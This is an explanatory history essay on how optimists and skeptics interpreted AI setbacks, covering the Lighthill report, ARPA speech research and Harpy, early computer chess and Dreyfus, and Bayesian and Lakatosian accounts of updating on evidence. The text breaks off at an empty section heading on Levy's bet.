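# How AI capability setbacks were read by optimists and skeptics, from the 1970s to today

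## Setbacks, camps and what it means to update

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking. The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Some of its founders thought the job might take only a couple of decades, but it has taken far longer. AI has missed forecast dates, lost government funding, stalled at the same test scores and failed in front of audiences. Observers have rarely agreed on whether these setbacks were delays or signs of a limit.

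In 1966 an advisory committee on machine translation reported that no computer had yet translated general scientific text and that none was about to. The US government then cancelled all its funding for translation projects, according to a standard textbook cited in Muehlhauser (2016), *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*. Donald Michie, who directed research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, blamed the failure on the assumption that a machine could translate a text without understanding its subject. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, illustrated the problem with a borrowed pair of sentences, in which city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they feared violence" or because "they advocated revolution". The grammar is identical, but "they" means the councilmen in the first sentence and the women in the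 second, and a reader needs some knowledge of politics to tell which. Michie concluded that translation needed "knowledge-based systems", programs that hold a model of what they are reading about. He saw the failure that had led officials to cut funding as a reason to fund the kind of AI that he and his colleagues favored.

### What counts as a setback

A capability setback is a result that suggests AI can do less than people had expected. Most examples fall into four kinds, which differ in how much they reveal.

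The simplest kind of setback is a missed forecast, when a predicted machine does not arrive by the date given. In 1962 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the key invention to about 1994, give or take ten years. Neither forecast came true. But a missed forecast counts only if someone really made it. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser doubted the quotation because he found so many errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

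An adverse assessment is an unfavourable review of the field by a person or a committee, such as the 1966 committee's report or the mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report on British AI. Because it is a judgement, its weight depends on the reviewer's reasons and prior beliefs.

Researchers measure AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Sometimes scores stop improving from one system to the next, or are much lower than the systems' general ability would suggest. These setbacks look more objective, and the scores are reliable, but the cause may be the system, the test, or what the developers were working on that year.

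The last kind of setback is the failed demonstration, such as the 2004 desert race in which robot vehicles got only a few miles. A public breakdown is vivid, but it is a single event with local causes, so it is weak evidence about what the technology will do in ten years.

All four kinds depend on what was expected, and people expect different things. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-5 in August 2025, Karpf, in *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, likened it to Apple's Vision Pro headset, which was very impressive compared with a rival headset but a huge disappointment after a year of promises. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, hailed the same model. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, judged it slightly better than its predecessors at some things and worse at others. These writers disagreed partly about GPT-5 itself and partly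 about what to judge it against.

### Two disagreements under one word

"Optimist" and "skeptic" can describe positions in two different arguments, one about how far and how soon AI will advance, and the other about how dangerous it will be. A capability optimist expects current methods to go far within years, while a capability skeptic expects them to stop short or take much longer. A risk position is a view on how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and a person can combine any risk position with either view of capability.

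In the 1970s, "optimism" about AI mostly meant confidence that machines would become capable. Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, and the disputes of the following years were about whether anything like that would happen. But researchers also thought about danger, and Michie published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that asked about capability and risk separately. Of those polled, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. Asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half of those who answered chose "negligible", most of the rest chose "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". AI Impacts (2015), a project that collects AI forecasts, found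 little about how the poll was conducted, so the percentages deserve only light weight, though they do show that opinions varied.

Michie also organized a meeting on the subject, which Powell (2023) reconstructed from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Ten men, nearly all machine intelligence researchers, met on Lake Como in June 1972 and listed risks that included losing control of systems too complex to understand. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told them it was "too early to speculate". The group was worried about these risks but signed a conclusion that put off action until the technology had developed further.

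Today capability optimists disagree about the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is listed at 10 to 25 per cent, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that machines smarter than people would kill everyone, at more than 95. Both expect machines to surpass people. The estimates use different time frames and definitions of catastrophe, so small differences between them mean little. AI researchers as a group are less alarmed but also divided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives figures from a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 because a minority gave very high figures.

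People use the same vocabulary for both arguments, so they often apply evidence from one to the other. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read quotes a Reddit user who felt "a lot less concerned" about superintelligence after trying GPT-5. That is reasonable if the concern is about timing, since a machine that arrives later threatens nobody in the meantime, but it has no bearing on how the machine would behave once it arrived. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates between opposing experts, finds that the argument over extinction depends on whether capability will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether the usual habit of fixing a technology after it fails applies when the first failure may be unrecoverable. A disappointing model bears a little on the first question but not on the second.

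### How much a result should move a belief

To update is to change a stated probability, date or plan because of a result. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress, did so in public. When it came out in April 2025, their median dates for "strong AGI" (AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply) were 2028, 2031 and 2031. Later that year, in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they gave 2030, 2035 and 2033, and attributed the shift to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

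Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how large a change should be. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the result, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if one view is true than if its rival is.

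Suppose a method has improved every year and two people dispute its future. One thinks the method is close to a ceiling. The other thinks progress comes in bursts. If the method is close to a ceiling, the chance of a stall next year is 0.6. If progress comes in bursts, the chance is 0.3. A stall therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 in favor of the ceiling. After a stall, someone who began at odds of 1 to 1 should move to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67 per cent.

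If the method keeps improving instead, belief in the ceiling must fall from 50 per cent to 36, because the chance of improvement was 0.4 with a ceiling and 0.7 without one. Before the result, the undecided person thinks a stall 45 per cent likely. Their belief would be 67 per cent after a stall and 36 per cent after an improvement, and the average of the two, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the original 50. Nobody can consistently expect the evidence to leave them more convinced than they are now. A skeptic who counts every stall as support but ignores every advance breaks this rule, and so does an optimist with the opposite habit.

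The rule does not make people agree, or at least not quickly. Suppose an optimist puts the probability of the ceiling at 10 per cent and a skeptic puts it at 90. After one stall, the optimist should be at 18 per cent and the skeptic at 95. Both have updated correctly, but they are nearly as far apart as before. The optimist would need four stalls in a row, each providing independent evidence, to think the ceiling more likely than not. So continued disagreement after a setback does not show that anyone is being stubborn.

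Some setbacks should change nobody's mind, because both sides thought them equally likely. The *AI 2027* team wrote a joint piece in *Asterisk* with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The two groups disagree sharply about the long run, but none of them would be much surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, and all of them thought AI might match human experts on the leading benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. A failed booking or a record benchmark score therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between their two views. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may have misunderstood the thesis. The thesis concerns how slowly society takes up any technology,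 and the quality of one model is weak evidence about that.

The weak point in this arithmetic is that people choose the 0.6 and the 0.3. After a stall, an optimist can sincerely remember having always thought stalls quite likely, which shrinks the ratio to 1.

### Explaining a result away

To absorb a result is to explain it without changing the original view. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) gave the best-known account of how this works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, he divided a scientific tradition, which he called a research programme, into a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. The core predicts nothing without the belt. For example, an astronomer can't use Newton's laws to predict where a planet will appear tonight without also assuming the positions and masses of the bodies involved.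 If the planet appears elsewhere, it follows only that at least one of the laws or assumptions is false. Scientists usually keep the core and change the belt.

Both camps have this structure. An optimist's core might be that systems that learn from data will become generally capable given enough of it, and the belt would include the assumptions that a given test measures the right ability and that a given training run went properly. A skeptic's core might be that such systems cannot really reason, and the belt would include the assumption that a particular test requires reasoning. The optimist then blames the test when systems fail it, and the skeptic blames it when they pass. *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices* adds that a false auxiliary assumption can also make a prediction come true by accident, so a successful demonstration can mislead just as a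 failed one can.

Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory's core. If the earth circles the sun, the nearest stars should seem to shift over the year. Astronomers detected no shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus, and they kept his theory anyway. The shift was real but too small for their instruments to measure until 1838. Newton's theory could not explain a drift in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers kept that theory too until Einstein offered a better one. Lakatos approved of that decision even though Newton turned out to be wrong.

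Probability theory supports him up to a point. The psychologist Samuel Gershman has argued, in work that *When Rituals Fail* summarizes, that blaming an auxiliary hypothesis is rational when the central belief is strong to begin with. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure that a method works and 60 per cent sure that an independent test of it is sound, and the test will succeed if both are true and fail otherwise. If it fails, the researcher's confidence in the test should fall from 60 per cent to 13, and confidence in the method from 90 to 78. Most of the blame falls on the weaker assumption, but a researcher who is still 90 per cent sure of the method has not updated enough.

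Lakatos would not excuse a protective belt that grows only in response to failed predictions. He called a programme progressive if its successive theories predict surprising new facts and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley used Newton's mechanics to predict the return of a comet. A degenerating programme predicts nothing new, or predicts wrongly and is then adjusted to fit the facts. His stock example was Marxism, whose defenders, he said, "cooked up" an explanation for each failed prediction after the event. Lakatos thought a degenerating programme could recover, as neural networks did in AI. Funding for these programs, which are loosely modeled on brain cells, dwindled to almost nothing after a critical book in 1969, but they now dominate the field.

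The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how individuals update their beliefs. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, he spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions and waiting to see how they turned out. Tetlock used Bayes' rule to check whether experts whose forecasts had failed revised their beliefs as much as they should have. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, the excuses he catalogued include that the timing was off, that the forecast was almost right, and that the expert was unlucky.

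Any of these can be true. Copernicus's followers could fairly have said "only the timing was off" when astronomers failed to detect the shift of the stars that his theory predicted. But people can also use the phrase to protect a belief forever. When Good moved his prediction from 1978 to 1994, he was defending it on timing, but he gave a specific date and so could be wrong again. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that he believed the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years". That may have been an honest statement of ignorance, but no stall in his lifetime could have counted against it.

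### Three questions

Someone's explanation of a result rarely shows whether they updated on it or absorbed it, because a good excuse and a good reason can use the same words. The difference shows in what they did before and after the result, and the same three questions help identify it for both optimists and skeptics.

It matters whether anyone named a test beforehand, because someone who says in advance which result would count, and how much, cannot adjust the likelihood ratio later to suit the outcome.

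We can judge whether someone updated after a setback by checking whether their forecasts or plans changed. A new date, a revised probability or a cancelled project leaves a record, while a change in tone is easy to make and hard to check.

Did the explanation predict something that later happened? This question applies Lakatos's standard to a single excuse. It is the slowest of the three to answer and can take decades.

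After the early setbacks in machine translation, the US government changed its plans completely. Michie did not lower his hopes, and thought that primitive but complete working models of machine intelligence were "not very far off". He set no date by which a knowledge-based translator would work, so no particular failure could have counted against him. His explanation held up better than his forecast. He was right that the early translators lacked knowledge of the world, but wrong about how machines would get it. The systems he admired used models of the world that programmers had written by hand. Programs now translate well, and can usually tell who feared violence and who advocated revolution, because they use neural networks trained on enormous quantities of text.

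## The Lighthill report and AI funding in the 1970s

Michie's plans for knowledge-based systems depended on the Science Research Council, the main source of money for British university science. His group at Edinburgh wanted the council to pay for an American computer, the PDP-10, because most American AI laboratories used that machine and Edinburgh could not share their programs without one. The council was also receiving a growing number of other funding applications for AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, decided to have an outsider assess the field, and in September 1971 he asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician who was famous for his work on fluid flow and had never worked on AI.

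Lighthill spent about two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and charged the council for 39 days' work. He finished in 1972. The council printed his survey with four replies early in 1973. That volume, *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), is the main record of the dispute.

Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that officials gave him a preliminary steer on the direction of an apparently independent report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes it as "quite a strong steer" and adds that the council seems to have been worried about costs. The historian Thomas Haigh, in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM, writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Michie's laboratory. The steer doesn't prove Haigh's claim, but it does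 make the verdict alone weak evidence about AI, because a reviewer who knows that officials expect an unfavourable review is likely to write one whether or not the field is healthy. Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so he was always likely to dislike the most abstract part of the field. His arguments therefore have to be judged separately from his verdict.

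### Automation, brains and the bridge

Lighthill sorted AI into three kinds of work. Advanced automation meant building machines to replace people at particular jobs, such as reading print or assembling products. Computer-based study of the nervous system meant writing programs that model how brains see, remember or use language, so that scientists can compare the models with experiments. He called the third category Building Robots and saw it as a "bridge" between the other two. By a robot he meant a device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so even a program that played draughts counted. He thought automation and brain modelling had clear aims and some respectable achievements. He thought the bridge deserved funding only if it supplied ideas to the other two, and he judged that it was failing to do so.

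Lighthill's map of the field settled much of the argument in advance, because it left no room for the study of intelligence as a subject in its own right. The map may have come from Michie, who had drawn the field as a dumbbell in a 1965 report to the same council, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a connecting bar marked with a question mark. Agar finds the two so similar that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie, directly or indirectly.

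### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out one general cause for the field's disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. Many AI programs of the time searched for a goal, such as a proof or a plan, by trying sequences of steps until one reached it. If a program can choose among n steps at each point and the goal lies r steps away, it faces nʳ possible sequences. With ten choices at each point, a computer that checks a million sequences a second would finish a six-step problem in one second, a twelve-step problem in about 12 days and an eighteen-step problem in about 32,000 years. Faster hardware helps very little, because a machine a thousand times faster gets only three steps further in the same time.

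A program can search less by using heuristics, rules of thumb that discard unpromising steps without proving that they are useless. If a heuristic cuts the ten choices at each step to three, the eighteen-step problem shrinks to about 387 million sequences, which the same computer can check in six and a half minutes. Lighthill accepted that heuristics worked. But the rules came from people who already understood the problem, so he credited the success to their knowledge and expected every new subject to need new rules. His favorite example was Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of chemicals from laboratory readings and did well because its makers had given it extensive knowledge of chemistry. He concluded that a program that could solve problems in general "seems as remote as ever".

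### How Lighthill's forecasts turned out

Lighthill put few dates on his claims, but we can now check several of them. He wrote that machine recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach". That was wrong within 25 years. By the late 1990s, American banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on millions of cheques a day. He also doubted that translation programs would become good enough to sell, because they would need detailed stored knowledge. He was wrong about that too, though it took longer to show.

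Lighthill wrote that the large sums spent on recognizing ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he thought machines could learn to recognize words only from tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. His judgment of past spending was defensible, because no system then available could follow ordinary speech, but he underestimated later progress. Four years after he wrote, an American system could handle a thousand words, although recognizers of the late 1990s still did much worse than human listeners.

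Lighthill's best forecast, which proved correct, was that nobody would develop highly general systems that could learn and organize a large body of knowledge before the end of the twentieth century. He attributed this view to students of the field in general. Some "able and respected" scientists had written to tell him that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000, but neither happened. He was also right that the 1970s were too early to build computer tutors that converse with pupils in ordinary language, since programs that do this well arrived only in the 2020s. He refused to speculate beyond 2000, so the recent success of general systems does not contradict him.

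Lighthill's boldest forecast was that AI would undergo "fission" within 25 years. Automation would join engineering, brain modelling would join psychology and neurobiology, and the work bridging them would lose its prestige and then its funding. He was about half right. By 1998, specialists in vision, speech, language and robotics had their own conferences and methods, and many avoided the name AI. But the field kept its societies and general research, and in the 2010s neural networks gave those specialties a common method again. His funding forecast is hard to count in his favor because he was advising the people who controlled the money.

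### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, wrote the longest reply. He argued that the B of Lighthill's category B should stand for "basic" research, which aimed to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not any brain or factory used them. He said most of the new concepts in AI had come from this work, including programming languages that researchers on automation and the brain also used. He thought missed forecasts were irrelevant to the merit of researchers' achievements, since nobody should expect a handful of scientists to match in 25 years what evolution had taken a million years to do. He also wrote that everyone in AI had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and that heuristics were meant to contain it. Since nobody could yet know whether heuristics would be enough for very large bodies of knowledge,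 he considered Lighthill's doubt on that point "almost an act of faith".

But Sutherland was also critical of British AI. He wrote that much of it was about seven years behind the three main American laboratories, and that there were too few first-class researchers to spend a sum like £1 million productively at once. He wanted the council to send young scientists to America, buy a PDP-10 and then support a few people generously for five to seven years. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill, but warned that it would be disastrous to treat AI as either a good thing or a bad thing, because the label covered too many different activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh thought that AI's main value lay in exact, testable models of human thought, and suggested calling the combined subject "cognitive science".

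Michie attacked the survey's methods. He pointed out that Lighthill had only read the work of the leading Americans on his list of fifty names, including Minsky and McCarthy, and did not have their opinions. Michie also compared robots to wind tunnels, an example aimed at Lighthill's expertise in aerodynamics. Engineers build wind tunnels to test theories of airflow. The theory of aerodynamics is the bridge between aircraft design and the study of birds, and nobody would give that role to "Building Wind-tunnels". Michie argued that robots were likewise test equipment for a theory of intelligence, which was still primitive. This is a strong answer to the charge that robots were useless, but Michie was asking the council to pay for a theory that did not yet exist.

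In June 1973 the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London in which Lighthill faced Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. McCarthy (1990), in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap*, recalled an exchange that the broadcast left out. Lighthill had argued that the bridge would have produced more applications by then if it were any good. McCarthy replied that physicists had studied turbulence, the irregular motion of fluids and a subject in Lighthill's own field, for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill said that it was time to give up on turbulence. If McCarthy remembered this correctly, Lighthill applied the same standard to his own science, but that standard would have ended research that later made considerable advances. The story rests on McCarthy's memory some 17 years later, and he gave the wrong year for the debate.

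McCarthy published his considered response to Lighthill in a scientific journal in 1974. His central complaint in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* was that Lighthill had overlooked AI's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving independently of both applications and animals. He also addressed one of Lighthill's best examples, which was that conventional engineering could already land an airliner more reliably than a pilot, without AI. McCarthy agreed, but noted that this required radio signals and a clear, straight runway. A machine that had to find a dirt strip with cows and potholes on it would need AI, he argued, and so would a machine that drove a car in traffic, for which the techniques were "not nearly ready".

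McCarthy declared that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", but he also found faults in the field. Too many researchers programmed a computer to do something new and reported that it worked without explaining how, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Some had invented general schemes for intelligence that turned out to be mistaken, and had published predictions of what computers would achieve by certain dates. He also thought that AI had contributed little to the study of the brain and that most of its practical contributions were peripheral to its central ideas. He rated the field "only moderately successful". McCarthy and Lighthill therefore agreed about much of the record but disagreed about whether a slow start was a reason to stop.

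### A success that changed nothing

Lighthill received the best evidence against his conclusions before he finished his report. Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about a simulated table-top covered with blocks. It moved the blocks as instructed, questioned ambiguous or impossible instructions, and answered questions about what it had done. Some researchers told Lighthill that they would have shared his gloom about the bridge until they saw Winograd's thesis, and he added a postscript addressing it.

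Lighthill praised the thesis warmly and admitted that by his own definition the program was a robot, one that had succeeded to an extent "undreamt-of" among builders of mechanical hands and eyes. But he credited its main contribution to the study of human language, a category he already approved of, and his view of the bridge category remained "unmodified". He noted that the program had needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming to hold a slow conversation about a few blocks, and that the combinatorial explosion would defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

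Part of Lighthill's argument was good, because it correctly predicted that SHRDLU's methods would not spread beyond small artificial worlds. Nobody scaled the program up to ordinary conversation, and Winograd himself became a critic of the approach in the 1980s. But SHRDLU should have left Lighthill's view of the bridge unchanged only if he thought such a program was just as likely whether the bridge was failing or working, and he had just called its success undreamt-of. Sutherland also objected that Winograd was not a "lone swallow", as Lighthill had put it, because he had used languages and techniques that bridge research had developed over ten years. If a skeptic can credit each success to a category he already admires, no success can count in favor of the category he doubts.

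Lighthill kept to this view. In November 1982 he wrote to the head of the council that the changes after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines". In 1986 he gave *Machine Intelligence News* an interview whose headline quoted him as saying that AI had developed "very much as I forecast". He had a case, because the AI that companies were buying in 1986 consisted mostly of programs filled with detailed knowledge of narrow subjects. This was the kind of success he had expected, and the market for these programs had not yet collapsed. But he left out handwriting and speech, and the programming languages behind much of that boom had come from the research he wanted to discourage. Agar found that Michie was still complaining well into the 1980s that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult enough experts. These complaints were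 about how Lighthill had reached his verdict and could not have shown whether it was right.

### A target met on time

Meanwhile, American researchers were running a much better test of one of Lighthill's claims. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), wanted computers that people could talk to. According to Science Applications Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975), the agency first asked a group of experts whether they could build a system in three years that would understand any speaker, in noise and without delay, with a 10,000-word vocabulary. They said no, but thought there was a good chance of building something more modest in five years, and ARPA accepted.

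In 1971 the group specified what the system had to do by 1976. It had to accept connected speech, in which words run into each other, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It had to handle 1,000 words within a limited subject, get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time, and respond within a few times the length of the utterance on a computer of a stated speed. The group wrote these requirements before anyone had built the system, and they covered nearly everything people tend to dispute after a machine passes or fails a test.

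The main difficulty was that sound alone does not determine the words. In one early experiment, experts tried to identify speech sounds from spectrograms, which show a recording's frequencies over time. They made errors on about a quarter of the sounds, even when allowed to hedge. When they could use a computer to look up words that fitted their guesses, and could judge which sentences were plausible, they identified 96 per cent of the words. So a speech program had to consider many possible words at each moment and use knowledge of the language to choose among them. This search also faced a combinatorial explosion.

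Harpy, a speech recognition system that Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon University, contained the combinatorial explosion with a technique called beam search. They first compiled all the sentences it would accept, with their pronunciations, into one large network. As speech came in, Harpy followed many paths through the network at once, but at each decision point it dropped every path that scored much worse than the best so far. In the eighteen-step problem with ten choices at each step, a program that keeps only the best 100 partial sequences examines at most 1,000 extensions per step, or 18,000 altogether, while a complete search would examine a million million million sequences. However, beam search sometimes discards the right answer early.

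Harpy met the target in September 1976. Reddy reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that it recognized document requests spoken by men and women with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, misunderstood 5 per cent of them, and ran about ten times faster than required. He called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget. Reddy led the work and had helped to set the target, but the target had been published in 1971.

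The result was narrower than the headline suggests, because Harpy could recognize only sentences in its predefined language and relied on sound patterns tuned to each speaker. In a separate test on spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2 per cent to 7 per cent when the same patterns had to serve every speaker, and to 11 per cent over the telephone. Its method also needed a lot of memory and did not extend easily to very large vocabularies. Harpy gave people reason to reconsider the view that such research was "wholly wasted", but no reason to stop doubting that machines would soon follow ordinary conversation.

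ARPA did not continue the program on its old scale, despite Harpy's success. In November 1975, ten months before Harpy's demonstration, ARPA's manager David Carlstrom had told researchers and military users in Washington that the program would end in another year, that funding was very strained, and that ARPA would probably find it hard to pay as much as before. He gave this warning before anyone knew the result, so the cut is weak evidence of what Harpy had shown, and more generally a budget can be a poor guide to the state of a technology.

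### Was there a winter?

Popular histories describe 1974 to 1980 as the first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest, and blame Lighthill for starting it. Haigh doubts that it happened. He counted members of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society of American computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. By then it included one in every eleven members of the association, which had grown by less than half since 1969. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books through the 1970s.

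These figures show that interest grew, at least in the United States, but they do not measure funding, and joining an interest group takes little commitment. Haigh acknowledges that the few laboratories that depended on large, informal ARPA grants may have suffered. Researchers from those laboratories wrote most of the memoirs, which may be why people remember the period as an AI winter, though most researchers in the field did not notice one.

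Where American laboratories lost funding, a change in US law was a more obvious cause than the Lighthill report. According to Communications of the ACM, Congress barred ARPA in 1973 from funding research without a direct military purpose because it was concerned that the armed forces had too much power over universities. McCarthy, who called the law the Mansfield Amendment, blamed it for a shift to short-range projects that left nothing worth remembering at one major institution. He did not think Lighthill had done much harm outside Britain. The law applied to all of ARPA's research, so it is not evidence of how officials rated the prospects of AI.

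The introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics and at the research council that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but nobody started another major effort until a review in September 1982 led to a national programme on knowledge-based systems. So there is good evidence of a winter in British funding and fair evidence of difficulties at a few American laboratories, but little evidence of a general retreat from AI.

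### The three questions in the 1970s

Only the speech researchers set a proper test in advance, with numbers and a date. Lighthill gave a 25-year horizon and said which part of AI would fail, but he admitted that his forecast was not specific in its details, and he put no date on his claim about handwriting. Sutherland and Michie named no result that would have convinced them the bridge was a mistake, though McCarthy had bet money on a chess program.

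The research council changed its plans after the report, and then changed them again. In 1982 two Cambridge scientists advised it to strengthen AI at Edinburgh. One of them, Needham, had sided with Lighthill nine years earlier. The main antagonists' views changed less. Lighthill gave the same verdict in 1986 as in 1972, and Michie was still complaining after his laboratory's best years had passed. In 1990 McCarthy wrote that human-level AI might take between five and 500 years, the same range he had given a reporter in 1977.

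Lighthill's explanation, the combinatorial explosion, predicted some of what followed. It was a good reason to expect that SHRDLU would not grow into a general conversationalist and that no general learning system would appear before 2000. But it did not justify writing off handwriting and speech recognition, because a program can get good enough results without searching every possibility. McCarthy's explanation, that the field still lacked basic ideas about how to represent knowledge in a computer, was right about how long the work would take. But he expected researchers to make progress on that problem before machines could learn much for themselves, and he thought statistical decision theory had proved to have little relevance to AI. The machines that eventually read handwriting and transcribed ordinary speech used statistical methods and learned from examples.

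## Computer chess: Dreyfus's doubts and a ten-year bet

McCarthy's wager on a chess program was part of an argument that had begun about ten years earlier. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years if the rules allowed it to compete. He published the forecast in 1958 with his colleague Allen Newell. Simon also predicted that in the same period a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. The chess prediction would be easier to check because it didn't depend on anyone's opinion of a theorem or a piece of music, though people could still argue about what a computer's victory or defeat meant.

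Many early researchers believed that anyone who understood great chess would also understand the core of human intelligence, according to a history that Muehlhauser quotes. If they were right, a computer chess champion would be strong evidence that general machine intelligence was near.

### The skill that Dreyfus thought was missing

Newell and Simon ran an AI programme at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate it. Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) compared Simon's forecast with the results so far. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos had beaten a beginner on a board of 36 squares. Nine years later programs used the full board but still played badly. Newell and Simon's program, which was never fully debugged, lost its last official game in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus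 saw the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in translation and theorem proving. He compared the researchers to alchemists who had distilled mercury from what seemed to be dirt and so kept expecting to make gold.

Chess programs worked by what Dreyfus called counting out, which means checking possible moves and replies one by one. The number of possibilities grows rapidly with each move ahead, so programmers added heuristics to limit the search. Dreyfus objected that every known heuristic either excluded some good moves or left too many to check. He also thought that better heuristics would become circular. To judge whether a piece is in danger, a program must consider whether the opponent can force checkmate, and to judge that, it must know which pieces are in danger.

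Dreyfus argued that good players avoid these difficulties because they count out moves only after something has caught their attention. He cited one of Simon's records of people thinking aloud, in which a player says, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended", and only then works through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and attributed it to fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of the whole board that makes one part of it look promising or dangerous. He asked why, if the player had unconsciously checked thousands of moves, that process did not continue until it found the best move instead of giving way to slow conscious counting.

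This is a good argument that people do two different things when they play chess, but it does not show that a machine must do both to win. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that checkers feels just as intuitive to its players. Yet Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion, was not designed to imitate human thought.

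### What Dreyfus wrote and what opponents heard

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and added that by Simon's timetable the championship was only two years away. Many people wrongly remember him as saying that computers would never play chess. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, then built a much stronger program, Mac Hack. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. The SIGART newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's 1965 sentence as the only comment.

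Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, and in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he complained that the writer Alvin Toffler had turned the sentence into a claim about all future computers. Papert doubted that it had ever been "a mere statement of fact", and the rest of the 1965 report partly supports him. In it, Dreyfus put chess in a class of activities that programmers could handle only to a small extent, and he wrote that significant developments there must await computers "of an entirely different sort". He granted that a computer could in principle calculate a finite game to the end, and he called the obstacle to doing so practical. So he never said that computer chess was impossible, but he did predict that digital computers would not get far with it.

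Dreyfus repeated the prediction in 1972. Mac Hack had lost every tournament game it had played in two years, and he wrote that it seemed to have reached "saturation", as one would expect given the limits of digital computers. He rated the best program a class C amateur, a modest club standard.

Optimists also made careless claims. Dreyfus quotes Papert, who in November 1966, a year before Simon's forecast fell due, defended it as a reasonable statement of "a possible goal for the near future". Calling the forecast a goal removed the deadline that could prove it false. Dreyfus also quotes Michie writing in October 1968 that machines could already play "at championship level", which was far from true.

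The game was weak evidence about the distant future, since Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur, but it showed that the stagnation he had reported was over. In seven years, programs had gone from losing to a novice child to beating an adult who knew how to play.

### Levy's bet

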